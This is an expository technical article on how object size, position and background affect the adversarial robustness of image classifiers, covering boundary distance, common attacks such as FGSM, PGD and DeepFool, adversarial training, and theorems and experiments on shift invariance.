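# How Object Size, Object Position and Background Affect the Adversarial Robustness of Image Classifiers

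## Decision boundaries, small perturbations and the parts of an image

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "gull" or "fire engine". Most are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using labelled pictures. A change to the pixels that a person would hardly see can switch the label these networks return, a weakness researchers have studied since the early 2010s. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the example of a photograph of a whale that a network labels "turtle" after such a change. A small change chosen to make the classifier err is called an adversarial perturbation.

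A network correctly labels a photograph of a gull over the sea. The photograph is 224 pixels on each side, and the gull takes up a 32 by 32 pixel square near one corner. Would the network be easier to fool if the gull were smaller, or in the middle of the frame, or standing in a car park? Size at least seems relevant, since Liang, Liu and Pun (2026) found in *OTI* that photographs with small objects tend to be easier to attack. But "easier to fool" can mean several things, which the literature does not always distinguish.

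### Distance to the boundary

A network receives the gull photograph as a list of 150,528 numbers (three colour values for each of 50,176 pixels), each between 0 and 1. The list is a point in a space with that many dimensions. For every point $x$ the network computes one score per class, and its answer $F(x)$ is the class with the highest score. The points with the answer "gull" fill some region of the space. The decision boundary is the set of points at which the answer switches from one class to another. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) gives the precise definition that a point lies on the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains two points with different answers.

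The distance to the boundary is then the size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that alters the answer:

$$\rho(x) = \inf_{\delta}\ \{\ \|\delta\| \ :\ F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)\ \}$$

*On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) uses this definition. The formula has an infimum ("inf") instead of a minimum because the nearest point may be exactly on the boundary, where the answer has not yet switched. The true label does not appear in the formula, so even a misclassified photograph has a distance to the boundary.

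The bars around $\delta$ stand for a norm, which measures size. Two norms are common. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value.

Suppose an attacker shifts all 150,528 values by 4/255, which is four steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image. The perturbation has an L-infinity norm of 4/255, or about 0.016, and an L2 norm of about 6.1. If the attacker makes the same shift only inside the gull's square, which holds 3,072 values, the L-infinity norm stays at 0.016 but the L2 norm drops to 0.87. An attacker confined to that square but allowed an L2 norm of 6.1 could shift each value there by 28/255, seven times as far. The choice of norm therefore bears on the question about size, because shifting more pixels by the same amount increases the L2 norm but not the L-infinity norm.

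### How attacks search for the boundary

In general, nobody can compute $\rho(x)$ exactly for a large network. Researchers instead run attacks, which are procedures that search for a perturbation that changes the network's prediction. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct label, and its gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising that value slightly would increase or decrease the loss.

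The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step. It moves every pixel value by the same amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

A perturbation of L-infinity size 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, gave to a photograph. Goodfellow and his co-authors explained this with a linear model. If the model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, a perturbation of L-infinity size $\epsilon$ can move its score by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,000 inputs, many invisible changes to the input can therefore add up to a large change in the score.

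Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set a budget (the largest allowed perturbation size) and move the image back within it after any small step that exceeds it. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget and may be run many times from different starting points.

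FGSM and PGD look for a perturbation of a given size that changes the label, whereas DeepFool looks for the smallest one. For a linear classifier with two classes and score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the distance from an image to the decision boundary is exactly $|f(x)| / \|w\|_2$, and the shortest path runs along $w$. DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the current image, moves to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found with DeepFool averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, against 4.7% for FGSM. The comparison somewhat favors DeepFool, because it stopped separately on each image, whereas FGSM used one step size for the whole dataset, the smallest that caused 90% of the images to be misclassified.

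By 2020, researchers were often reporting that a defence worked after testing it with one badly tuned attack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack to address this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack, still the usual reference, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third searches for small perturbations, and the fourth uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models and measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for nearly all of them, by more than 10% for 13 models.

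All of these attacks except the gradient-free one need access to the network's internals. A transfer attack avoids this by building the perturbation on a surrogate network and then trying it on the victim. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reported that such attacks fooled a commercial classifier from Amazon 96% of the time and one from Google 89% of the time. In early work, transfer between networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, took large perturbations. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) that images with very small perturbations fooled the network they were built on but transferred poorly. With a typical change of about 23 steps out of 255 per value, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% of the images correctly.

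Whether a perturbation made for one network fools another still depends heavily on the pair of networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a repeated version of FGSM on the network ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, an older convolutional network called VGG-16 36.5% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, 7.5% of the time. The last figure shows that perturbations aimed at another network's boundary seldom cross the transformer's boundary, which could still be close to the original images.

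### What an attack can and cannot measure

A successful attack finds one point on the far side of the decision boundary. This gives only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because a nearer crossing may exist in a direction the attack never tried. The bound can be well above the true distance. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) describes an image for which one attack stopped at a distance of 0.494 although a crossing lay at 0.178. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation either, as its inventors pointed out, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) starts from the cases where it fails to.

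Many papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under an attack of a stated size, or budget. The usual budgets for ImageNet are 3.0 in L2 and 4/255 in L-infinity. Robust accuracy at one budget shows how many images lie farther than that budget from the decision boundary, but not how far each image is above or below the cutoff. Suppose one network has all its images at distance 3.1, and another has half at 2.9 and half at 10. The first network scores 100% at a budget of 3.0 and zero at 4.0, while the second scores 50% at both.

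Real models also change rank as the perturbation budget changes. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) measured ten robust ImageNet models across a range of L-infinity budgets, and every one moved at least two places in the ranking. They recommend reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, using attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification on each image.

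A badly chosen perturbation budget can completely hide the effect of object size. At 16/255, 99.6% of the images fool ResNet-50, so the attack's success rate can hardly differ between small and large objects, even if photographs of small objects are half as far from the decision boundary as the others.

The attack success rate, the share of images that an attack causes a network to misclassify, has the same limitation, and it can also include errors that the attack did not cause. Wang and colleagues' formula counts every attacked image with a wrong final label, including any that the network already misclassified before the attack. Liu and colleagues avoided this by testing only on images that all their networks classified correctly. The difference matters when the object is small, because small objects are harder to recognise even without an attack.

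### Convolution, shift invariance and adversarial training

Most of the evidence on object size and position concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position, which produces a map of where a pattern occurs. Pooling steps then shrink the maps. To turn the final maps into class scores, some networks flatten them into a list and attach a separate weight to each position, so a gull in the corner can affect the scores differently from a gull in the centre. Others use global average pooling, which replaces each map with its mean and so discards position.

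A network is shift invariant if it gives the same answer wherever the object lies. Convolution followed by global average pooling comes close to this, though image edges and downsampling weaken it somewhat in practice. The averaging also dilutes the response to a small object. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-pixel photograph to maps of 7 by 7 positions, and a 32-pixel gull takes up about one of those 49. If only that position responded to the gull, the gull would add only 1/49 of that response to the mean. Whether this brings the decision boundary closer depends on the weights the network learns to apply to the mean.

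Adversarial training changes the boundary by changing what the network trains on. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images, with their correct labels, into the training of a network for handwritten digits, and its error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure with two nested steps:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

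The inner step uses PGD to find, for each training image $x$ with label $y$, a perturbation within the budget that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on those perturbed images. In 2017 this method gave 46% accuracy under the strongest attack tested on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. All 30 robust models in the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues were trained with some form of it. The method usually reduces accuracy on unperturbed images.

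### Object region and background

The object region, or foreground, is the set of pixels that show the thing the label names. Everything else is background, including parts that carry information about the label, such as the sea behind the gull. The object area ratio is the object region's share of all pixels, here 1,024 out of 50,176, or 2%. The formula Liang and colleagues print for this ratio also divides by the number of colour channels, so their values for colour photographs are a third of the plain share, but the ordering of images is the same.

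To compute the ratio, researchers need a mask, a map that marks each pixel as object or background. Drawing masks by hand is the most reliable method but also the slowest. Researchers can instead use a segmentation network, which assigns pixels to object classes, or a saliency detector, which marks whatever stands out in the image. Liang and his co-authors used a saliency detector for ImageNet, reasoning that the conspicuous object in its images is usually the labelled one, and hand-drawn masks for a set of medical images. Errors at the edge of a mask matter more for small objects. A mask one pixel too wide on every side overstates the area of a 32-pixel-wide square by 13% and that of a 160-pixel-wide square by 2.5%.

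Masks allow several kinds of experiment. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) cuts objects out and places them on plain black, plain white or random noise. An experimenter can also leave the photograph whole and let the attack alter only the gull, or only the sea. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, define a distance of this restricted kind, the smallest perturbation within a chosen set of directions, and call it the margin. It can never be smaller than the unrestricted distance. (Theoretical papers sometimes use "margin" for the whole gap between two classes.)

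### Three questions that are easy to merge

How near the boundary lies is a question about the smallest perturbation, and $\rho(x)$ answers it.

Researchers often use saliency maps to study which pixels a network uses. A saliency map is the gradient of the winning class's score, and it shows where a slight change to the image would change that score most. Despite the name, it is unrelated to the saliency detector. Etmann and colleagues prove that, for a linear two-class classifier with no constant term, an image's distance to the decision boundary equals the size of the image's component along the saliency map. In the deep networks they tested, this relationship held on average but was often weaker for individual images.

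Sensitivity to a changed background is a separate question from sensitivity to small perturbations, because replacing sea with a car park is a very large perturbation in any norm. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measures sensitivity to the background by pasting objects onto backgrounds from their own class and onto random ones, and taking the difference in accuracy.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives a toy example with pictures, say 5 by 5 pixels, that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is brighter by a small amount $a$ in vertical-line pictures and darker by $a$ in horizontal-line pictures. A linear classifier that adds up all the pixels therefore labels every picture correctly while ignoring the direction of the line. A vertical-line picture is $\sqrt{25}\,a$ from the decision boundary, which is 0.05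 for $a = 0.01$, so an invisible darkening is enough to reach the boundary. Twenty of the 25 pixels are background, and giving a vertical line the other class's background flips the label.

Raising $a$ to 0.2 increases the distance to the boundary twentyfold, to 1.0. The classifier still gives the same pixels equal weight, and it still misclassifies the image when the background is swapped. Conversely, a classifier that uses only the gull's own pixels gives the same output over the sea and in a car park, but the image can still be very close to the decision boundary if gulls and terns differ only by a faint shade of grey in those pixels.

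## What can be proved about small objects and shift invariance

A small object might make a photograph easy to attack for two reasons. First, covering the object changes only a small part of the picture, so any classifier, however good, must switch its answer after a fairly small change. Second, the object contributes little to an average over the whole picture, and a shift-invariant network, which gives the same answer wherever the object lies, may rely on such an average. This second argument has been proved only for very simple pictures, and experiments have given conflicting results about how much of it applies to trained networks.

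### Erasing the object

If an object covers $k$ pixels of a greyscale picture and each of them differs from the background by the same amount $c$, the contrast, then painting over the object with background is a perturbation with an L2 norm of $c\sqrt{k}$ and an L-infinity norm of $c$. A classifier that labels both the original picture and the empty one correctly must change its answer somewhere between them, so the original picture is at most $c\sqrt{k}$ from the decision boundary in L2 and at most $c$ in L-infinity.

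At equal contrast, an object with a quarter of the area has half the L2 bound. The L-infinity bound does not depend on $k$, so if photographs of small objects are easier to attack under an L-infinity budget, the reason can't be that the objects are easier to cover.

For most photographs, the L2 bound is also well above the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. The gull in the 32 by 32 square has 3,072 colour values, so covering it at a contrast of 0.3 requires an L2 perturbation of 16.6. At that contrast, the bound drops to 3.0 only when the object shrinks to about 33 pixels, which is smaller than a 6 by 6 patch.

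A network can exceed the bound, but only by being wrong: it would have to go on answering "gull" for an empty sea. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example, because the true label has changed and the network's answer has not. They illustrate it with an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". An edit that removes the ball has an L2 norm of 23.2, while a perturbation that a person can barely see has a norm of 24.3. Any network that resists every perturbation as large as the faint one must therefore still answer "tennis ball" when the ball is gone. (They describe the edited picture as one of a strawberry, and concede that the case is ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects.)

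In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an evenly spread change with an L2 norm of 24.3 alters each value by about 16 steps out of 255. A change with a norm of 23.2, confined to a square of 27 by 27 pixels, can shift that square by half the brightness range, so two very different changes can have nearly the same norm.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give two more examples in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an L2 norm of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed it by 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They argue that such cases must occur in any collection of images that contains small objects. For each image $x$, they define $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that gives the image a different true label. A network trained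 to ignore perturbations larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ will mislabel some images whose true label has changed. If it is trained only on smaller perturbations, larger ones that leave the true label unchanged may still fool it. A single limit on perturbation size for all images cannot avoid both errors, because $\varepsilon^*(x)$ is smaller for small objects than for large ones.

In 2020 no ImageNet network resisted perturbations nearly that large, so they tested the argument on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They edited 50 digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.4. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new label. One published network came with a sound proof that it would give at least 87% of the test digits their correct original labels under any change of that size. Because the judges gave most of the hand-edited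 digits new labels, the network agreed with them on only 12% of those digits.

Ordinary networks can be fooled by perturbations far smaller than these limits. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations had an average norm of 0.19% of the image's. For a mid-grey photograph that is about 0.4, roughly a fortieth of the norm needed to cover the gull, so these limits don't explain why the decision boundary is so close to the image.

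### A white dot and a black dot

One candidate is shift invariance. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied it using two classes with one image each: a single white pixel on grey, and a single black pixel on grey. Brightness is measured relative to the grey, so the background is 0, the white pixel is $+1$ and the black pixel is $-1$. All shifts are circular, so pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

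Their first theorem concerns linear classifiers that must give the same answer for every shifted copy of a training picture. It depends on one number per picture, which engineers call the DC component:

$$f_{dc}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels, so $f_{dc}$ is the mean brightness times $\sqrt{d}$. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the mean brightness, so it can separate the two classes only if every picture in one class has a higher DC component than every picture in the other. The largest possible margin, defined here as the whole gap between the classes, is the lowest DC component in the brighter class minus the highest in the darker one. The classifier that achieves this margin gives every pixel the same weight.

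The proof averages over shifts. Let $w$ be the list of weights, scaled to length 1, and let $x^s$ be the picture shifted by $s$ pixels. Adding up all $d$ shifted copies of $x$ gives a flat picture, because every pixel value visits every position once. The average score over the shifts is therefore

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s} w^\top x^s = f_{dc}(w)\, f_{dc}(x)$$

If $x_1$ is a picture from the darker class and $x_2$ is one from the brighter class, some shift of $x_2$ scores no higher than the average over its shifts, and some shift of $x_1$ scores no lower than the average over its shifts. The gap between the classes is thus at most $f_{dc}(w)\,(f_{dc}(x_2) - f_{dc}(x_1))$. For weights of length 1, $f_{dc}(w)$ is at most 1, with equality only when all the weights are equal. Equal weights also give every shift of a picture the same score, so the gap reaches the full difference in DC components.

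For the dots, the gap is 2 without shifts and $2/\sqrt{d}$ with them. Each picture is half that far from the boundary, so the distance for a 28 by 28 picture is 1 without shifts and 0.036 with them. An attacker can fool the classifier that uses the mean by darkening every pixel by $1/d$, or 0.0013. The picture still plainly shows a white dot on grey, but the classifier assigns it to the black-dot class. To fool the other classifier, the attacker has to turn the dot grey, a change whose size equals the erasure bound ($c\sqrt{k}$ with $c = 1$ and $k = 1$).

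### From linear classifiers to networks

Networks aren't linear, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Singla and colleagues therefore used the theory of infinitely wide networks. As layers grow wider, each weight needs to change less during training. In the limit, the trained network scores a new picture by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training pictures. The similarity function, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the architecture.

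Singla and colleagues compare two such networks, each trained on one picture $x$ and its negative $-x$, like the two dots. One is fully connected, so every pixel has its own weight to every unit in the next layer. The other is convolutional, with circular padding and global average pooling. They prove that both networks have flat decision boundaries. The fully connected network's boundary is the plane perpendicular to $x$. The convolutional network's boundary is the plane on which the pixels sum to zero, so it uses only the mean brightness, as the linear classifier does. Their proof implies that the convolutional network's score for a new picture $z$ is $\sum z_i / \sum x_i$.

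The boundaries are flat because the two training pictures are $x$ and $-x$. The similarity function is nonlinear, but its nonlinear terms are the same for both pictures and cancel when the network subtracts one similarity from the other. A third training picture could prevent this cancellation. The theorem also assumes infinite width, two layers, no bias terms (constants added before the nonlinearity), training that finds the minimum-norm solution fitting both pictures, and an invertible matrix of similarities. In this setting, the last assumption excludes pictures whose pixels sum to zero, because the convolutional network's similarity function would give the same values for $x$ and $-x$.

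These are strong assumptions, but networks of ordinary width behaved as predicted on the dots. Singla and colleagues trained a fully connected network and a shift-invariant one, then attacked each with a method that looks for the smallest L2 perturbation. The average perturbation that fooled the network was close to 1 for the fully connected network and about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the shift-invariant one. The shift-invariant network therefore becomes easier to fool as the grey background grows, although this alone does not settle whether extra pixels harm a network in general.

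### An object of any size

A dot is an extreme case of a small object, and the first theorem extends easily to larger objects. The following extension is not in Singla and colleagues' paper. Let the object cover $k$ of the $d$ pixels, with contrast $+c$ in one class and $-c$ in the other, on a background of 0.

If the object is always in the same place, the best linear classifier gives equal weight to the object's pixels and none to the background. Its distances are the erasure bounds, $c\sqrt{k}$ in L2 and $c$ in L-infinity. A shift-invariant linear classifier has to add up all $d$ pixels. Their sum is $\pm ck$, and changing every pixel by $ck/d$ brings it to zero. That perturbation has an L2 norm of $ck/\sqrt{d}$ and an L-infinity norm of $ck/d$. The ratios of the distances with and without shift invariance are

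$$\frac{ck/\sqrt{d}}{c\sqrt{k}} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} \quad \text{in L2,} \qquad \frac{ck/d}{c} = \frac{k}{d} \quad \text{in L-infinity.}$$

The L-infinity ratio is the object area ratio, and the L2 ratio is its square root. On a 28 by 28 picture ($d = 784$) with $c = 0.5$, the largest contrast that both classes can have around mid-grey on a scale from 0 to 1, the distances are:

| Object | Area ratio | L2, fixed place | L2, shift invariant | L-infinity, fixed place | L-infinity, shift invariant |
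|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.13% | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| 7 × 7 | 6.25% | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 14 × 14 | 25% | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 28 × 28 | 100% | 14.0 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For the 7 by 7 object, $k = 49$, and requiring shift invariance cuts the L2 distance to a quarter and the L-infinity distance to a sixteenth. Object size therefore affects the L-infinity distance too, which the erasure bound could not establish. The gull fills 1/49 of its photograph, so by the same formulas its L2 distance would shrink by a factor of 7 and its L-infinity distance by a factor of 49.

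When an L-infinity attacker changes every pixel by the same amount, the background contributes a share $(d-k)/d$ of the change in the sum, which is 94% for the 7 by 7 object. An attacker restricted to the background needs a change of 0.033 per pixel, compared with 0.031 when every pixel can change. An attacker restricted to the object has to change each of its pixels by the full 0.5, which erases it. The corresponding L2 figures are 0.90 for the background alone, 3.5 for the object alone and 0.875 for the whole image. The background is plain grey in both classes, so it carries no information about the label.

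Position makes no difference in this model, because a sum over all the pixels is the same wherever the object lies. Any measured effect of position must come from something the model leaves out, such as the edges of the image or training photographs in which the object is centered.

### Whether invariance itself is to blame

Mean brightness is the only linear quantity that is unchanged by every shift, but many nonlinear quantities are unchanged too. For example, one rule adds the brightest pixel value to the darkest and classifies the picture as "white dot" if the total is positive. The total is $1 + 0 = 1$ for the white-dot picture and $0 + (-1) = -1$ for the black-dot picture, and shifting the picture changes neither. The smallest attack that moves the white-dot picture to the boundary lowers the dot and one background pixel by a half each. This has an L2 norm of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71,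 however many pixels the picture has. On a 28 by 28 picture, that is about twenty times the distance for the mean-brightness rule.

No shift-invariant classifier can keep both pictures more than $\sqrt{2}/2 \approx 0.71$ from its decision boundary. A picture with a white dot in one place and a picture with a black dot in another are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and the boundary has to cross the straight line between them, so at least one lies within $\sqrt{2}/2$ of it. A classifier that doesn't have to handle shifts can reach a distance of 1. Shift invariance therefore unavoidably reduces the achievable distance here, but by a factor of 1.4 rather than $\sqrt{d}$.

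The same reasoning works for larger objects. A classifier can compare the picture with every shifted copy of both patterns and pick the class of the nearest copy. Its distance is then $c\sqrt{k/2}$, provided the object covers at most half the picture and two copies can fit without overlapping. For the 7 by 7 object, this distance is 2.5, compared with 3.5 for a classifier designed for an object in one fixed place and 0.875 for one that uses the mean.

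Convolutional networks can represent such rules. Global max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each map, gives the brightest-plus-darkest rule directly. Even global average pooling works if the filters ignore small changes in brightness. With a threshold of 0.29 on each pixel before the averaging, the distance for the dots is again 0.71. This threshold needs a bias term, which the networks in the theorem lack. So the weakness comes from the boundary that training produces, which is one of many that a shift-invariant network could have.

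Training does not reliably choose the most distant boundary. The 2022 thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* contrasts deep networks with support vector machines, an older kind of classifier designed to maximise its distance from the training points, and notes that deep networks have no such guarantee in the space of images. Singla and colleagues built two artificial classes in which every example contained a component of strength $p$ shared by its whole class. This guaranteed that some linear classifier would have a distance of at least $p/\sqrt{2}$, which is 0.21 at $p = 0.3$. The fully connected networks they trained had average distances between 0.17 and 0.18, so that linear classifier would have been more robust.

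The choice of pictures to attack also matters. In the dot experiment, the fully connected network had a distance of 1 when the dot was where it had been in training. If the dot moves by one pixel, it lands on a pixel with zero weight, and the picture is exactly on the boundary. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) prove a general version of this for linear networks whose layers respect a given set of transformations, such as shifts or rotations, and which are trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. Across all transformed copies of the training pictures, the invariant network's smallest distance is always at least as large as that of a fully connected network trained on the same pictures. For the dots, the smallest distance is $1/\sqrt{d}$ for the invariant network and zero for the fully connected one.

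Chen and Zhu also prove that building the symmetry into a linear network leads to the same classifier as training a fully connected one on all the transformed copies. Their results describe the classifier that training converges to, which it may approach extremely slowly. The loss of robustness in the dot example therefore comes from having to recognise the dot everywhere, whether that requirement comes from the architecture or the training data. The loss is smaller when the object can appear in fewer places. If the 7 by 7 object can appear in only four separate places, the best linear classifier spreads its weight over those four, and its distance falls from 3.5 to 1.75 instead of 0.875.

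### What trained networks do

Singla and colleagues then tested whether more shift-invariant networks are less robust on real pictures. They measured invariance by consistency, the percentage of cases in which a network gives the same class after a random shift. On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, they compared fully connected networks with fully shift-invariant convolutional ones. The two kinds were about equally accurate on unperturbed pictures. Under PGD attacks in both norms, the fully connected networks kept more of their accuracy, especially at large budgets. Their consistency on MNIST was only 16% to 21%.

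In another test, they varied the padding in convolutional networks trained on MNIST. Each network had one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the whole picture. Without padding, such a filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. With more circular padding, the filter can slide further and the network becomes more shift invariant. Consistency stayed near 18% for small amounts of padding, then rose to 38% at 20 pixels, 71% at 24 and 98% at 28. The more consistent networks were less robust. Because the size and number of filters stayed the same, this test comes closer than any of their other tests on real pictures to changing shift invariance alone.

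The comparisons on harder datasets point the same way, but many other things differ between the networks:

- On photographs of house numbers (SVHN), ResNets were much more accurate than fully connected networks before the attack and less accurate under it, especially at large budgets.
- On CIFAR-10, five ResNet variants had consistencies above 75%, against 35% for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and 29% for a fully connected one. The accuracy of the last two started lower and fell more slowly as the attack grew.
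- On ImageNet, AlexNet had a consistency of 78%, and the other convolutional networks were all above 85%. AlexNet was also the most robust by a clear margin.
- Two vision transformers had consistencies of 84% and 78%, against 87% and 88% for two ResNets with the same pretraining, and the transformers were much more robust.

AlexNet differs from a ResNet in depth, in accuracy and in its use of large fully connected layers at the end, and Singla and colleagues could not rule out these differences as explanations for its greater robustness. They did address batch normalisation (a rescaling step inside many networks, which other researchers had linked to adversarial vulnerability), pointing out that AlexNet was also more robust than VGG networks without it. Their attack in the tests on small datasets was also fairly weak, with ten steps of PGD from one random start, and weak attacks can exaggerate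 the robustness of some architectures more than that of others. MNIST digits sit in the centre of the picture, so a network gains nothing on this dataset from recognising them elsewhere. None of these tests sorted the pictures by object size, so they provide little evidence about the square-root law in the table.

The link between transformers and low consistency also does not hold across newer models. *Lost in Translation* (2024) measured the consistency of ImageNet classifiers under shifts of up to 9 pixels. ResNet-50 had a consistency of 91.6%, while DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels, reached 95.9% and the convolutional ConvNeXt-L 96.3%. None of them is close to strict invariance when an adversary picks the shift. In the worst case at 9 pixels, the prediction stayed the same for 70% of the images with ResNet-50, 84% with DINOv2 and 86% with ConvNeXt-L. Theorems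 about exact invariance therefore describe these networks only approximately.

The most telling experiment in Singla and colleagues' paper is one in which shift invariance helped. They made two artificial datasets of signals 2,000 values long, with $n$ mutually orthogonal signals in each class. In one dataset the signals were random. In the other they were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even frequencies in the other. The average L2 distances found by the attack were:

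| Signals and network | 50 per class | 100 per class | 200 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

The convolutional network was two to three times easier to attack on the random signals and two to three times harder on the waves. Singla and colleagues attribute the difference to how many dimensions the shifted copies of a signal occupy. The shifted copies of a single random signal spread over all 2,000 dimensions, so a shift-invariant network has to separate far more points than the training set contains. A shifted sine wave is a mixture of the original sine and the matching cosine, so shifting adds no new dimensions.

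The result can also be read in a way that fits the rest of the theory. Every one of these waves averages to zero, so by the first theorem no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate the two classes. The convolutional network therefore couldn't use mean brightness and had to learn a nonlinear feature, presumably something close to the strength of each frequency, and its boundary ended up farther from the data. On this reading, shift invariance was harmful when the data contained a weak shortcut that survives shifting, and useful otherwise. Photographs probably combine both cases, since two classes can differ slightly in average colour and strongly in local shape.

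### Later work on symmetry and robustness

Much of the later research on invariant networks measures a different kind of robustness, in which the adversary moves the picture instead of adding a perturbation. In an early example, *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) found that networks with built-in rotation symmetry were significantly more robust to small rotations and translations. (A layer is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching way, as happens when a convolutional layer's input shifts.)

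Several groups have since made networks exactly invariant to shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) did this for a convolutional network and guaranteed its accuracy against shift attacks, while losing 1.08% in ordinary accuracy. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applied the same idea to transformers and reports that the worst shift within 6 pixels reduced accuracy by about 2% in a very small model and by less than 1% in a larger one, compared with 25% and 14% for the unmodified models. However, *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) reports that a strictly invariant transformer has a clear advantage against circular shifts but performs much like its less strict variants against practical translations, where new image content enters at the edge.

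This is consistent with Singla and colleagues. The mean-brightness rule for the dots is perfectly robust to shifts, even though moving the dot by one pixel is a perturbation of L2 norm 1.41. Uniformly darkening the image makes the same rule fail at an L2 norm of only 0.036.

Studies of ordinary norm-bounded attacks on symmetric networks have produced conflicting results. Singla and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam in which adding rotation invariance, through either the training data or the architecture, lowered robustness. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) report the opposite in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*. They gave small convolutional networks layers equivariant to quarter-turn rotations and a branch that processes the picture at several sizes with shared weights. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, the ordinary network kept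 2.5% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01. The multi-size branch raised this to 21.3%, the rotation layers to 24.7% and both together to 29.6%.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues also built a ten-layer network for CIFAR-10 in which every convolutional layer was rotation-equivariant. Without adversarial training, it kept 65.0% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01, close to the 67.0% of an adversarially trained ordinary network. At 0.05 the figures were 37.8% and 42.1%. These are large effects, and if they held up under stronger attacks, they would be hard to reconcile with the idea that invariance generally reduces robustness. But the experiments used only FGSM and PGD and only small pictures, both of which the paper lists as limitations. The results on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures are also uneven. At a budget of 0.01, adding the rotation branch raised average accuracy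 under attack from 7.3% to 13.6%, but adding both branches lowered it to 3.0%.

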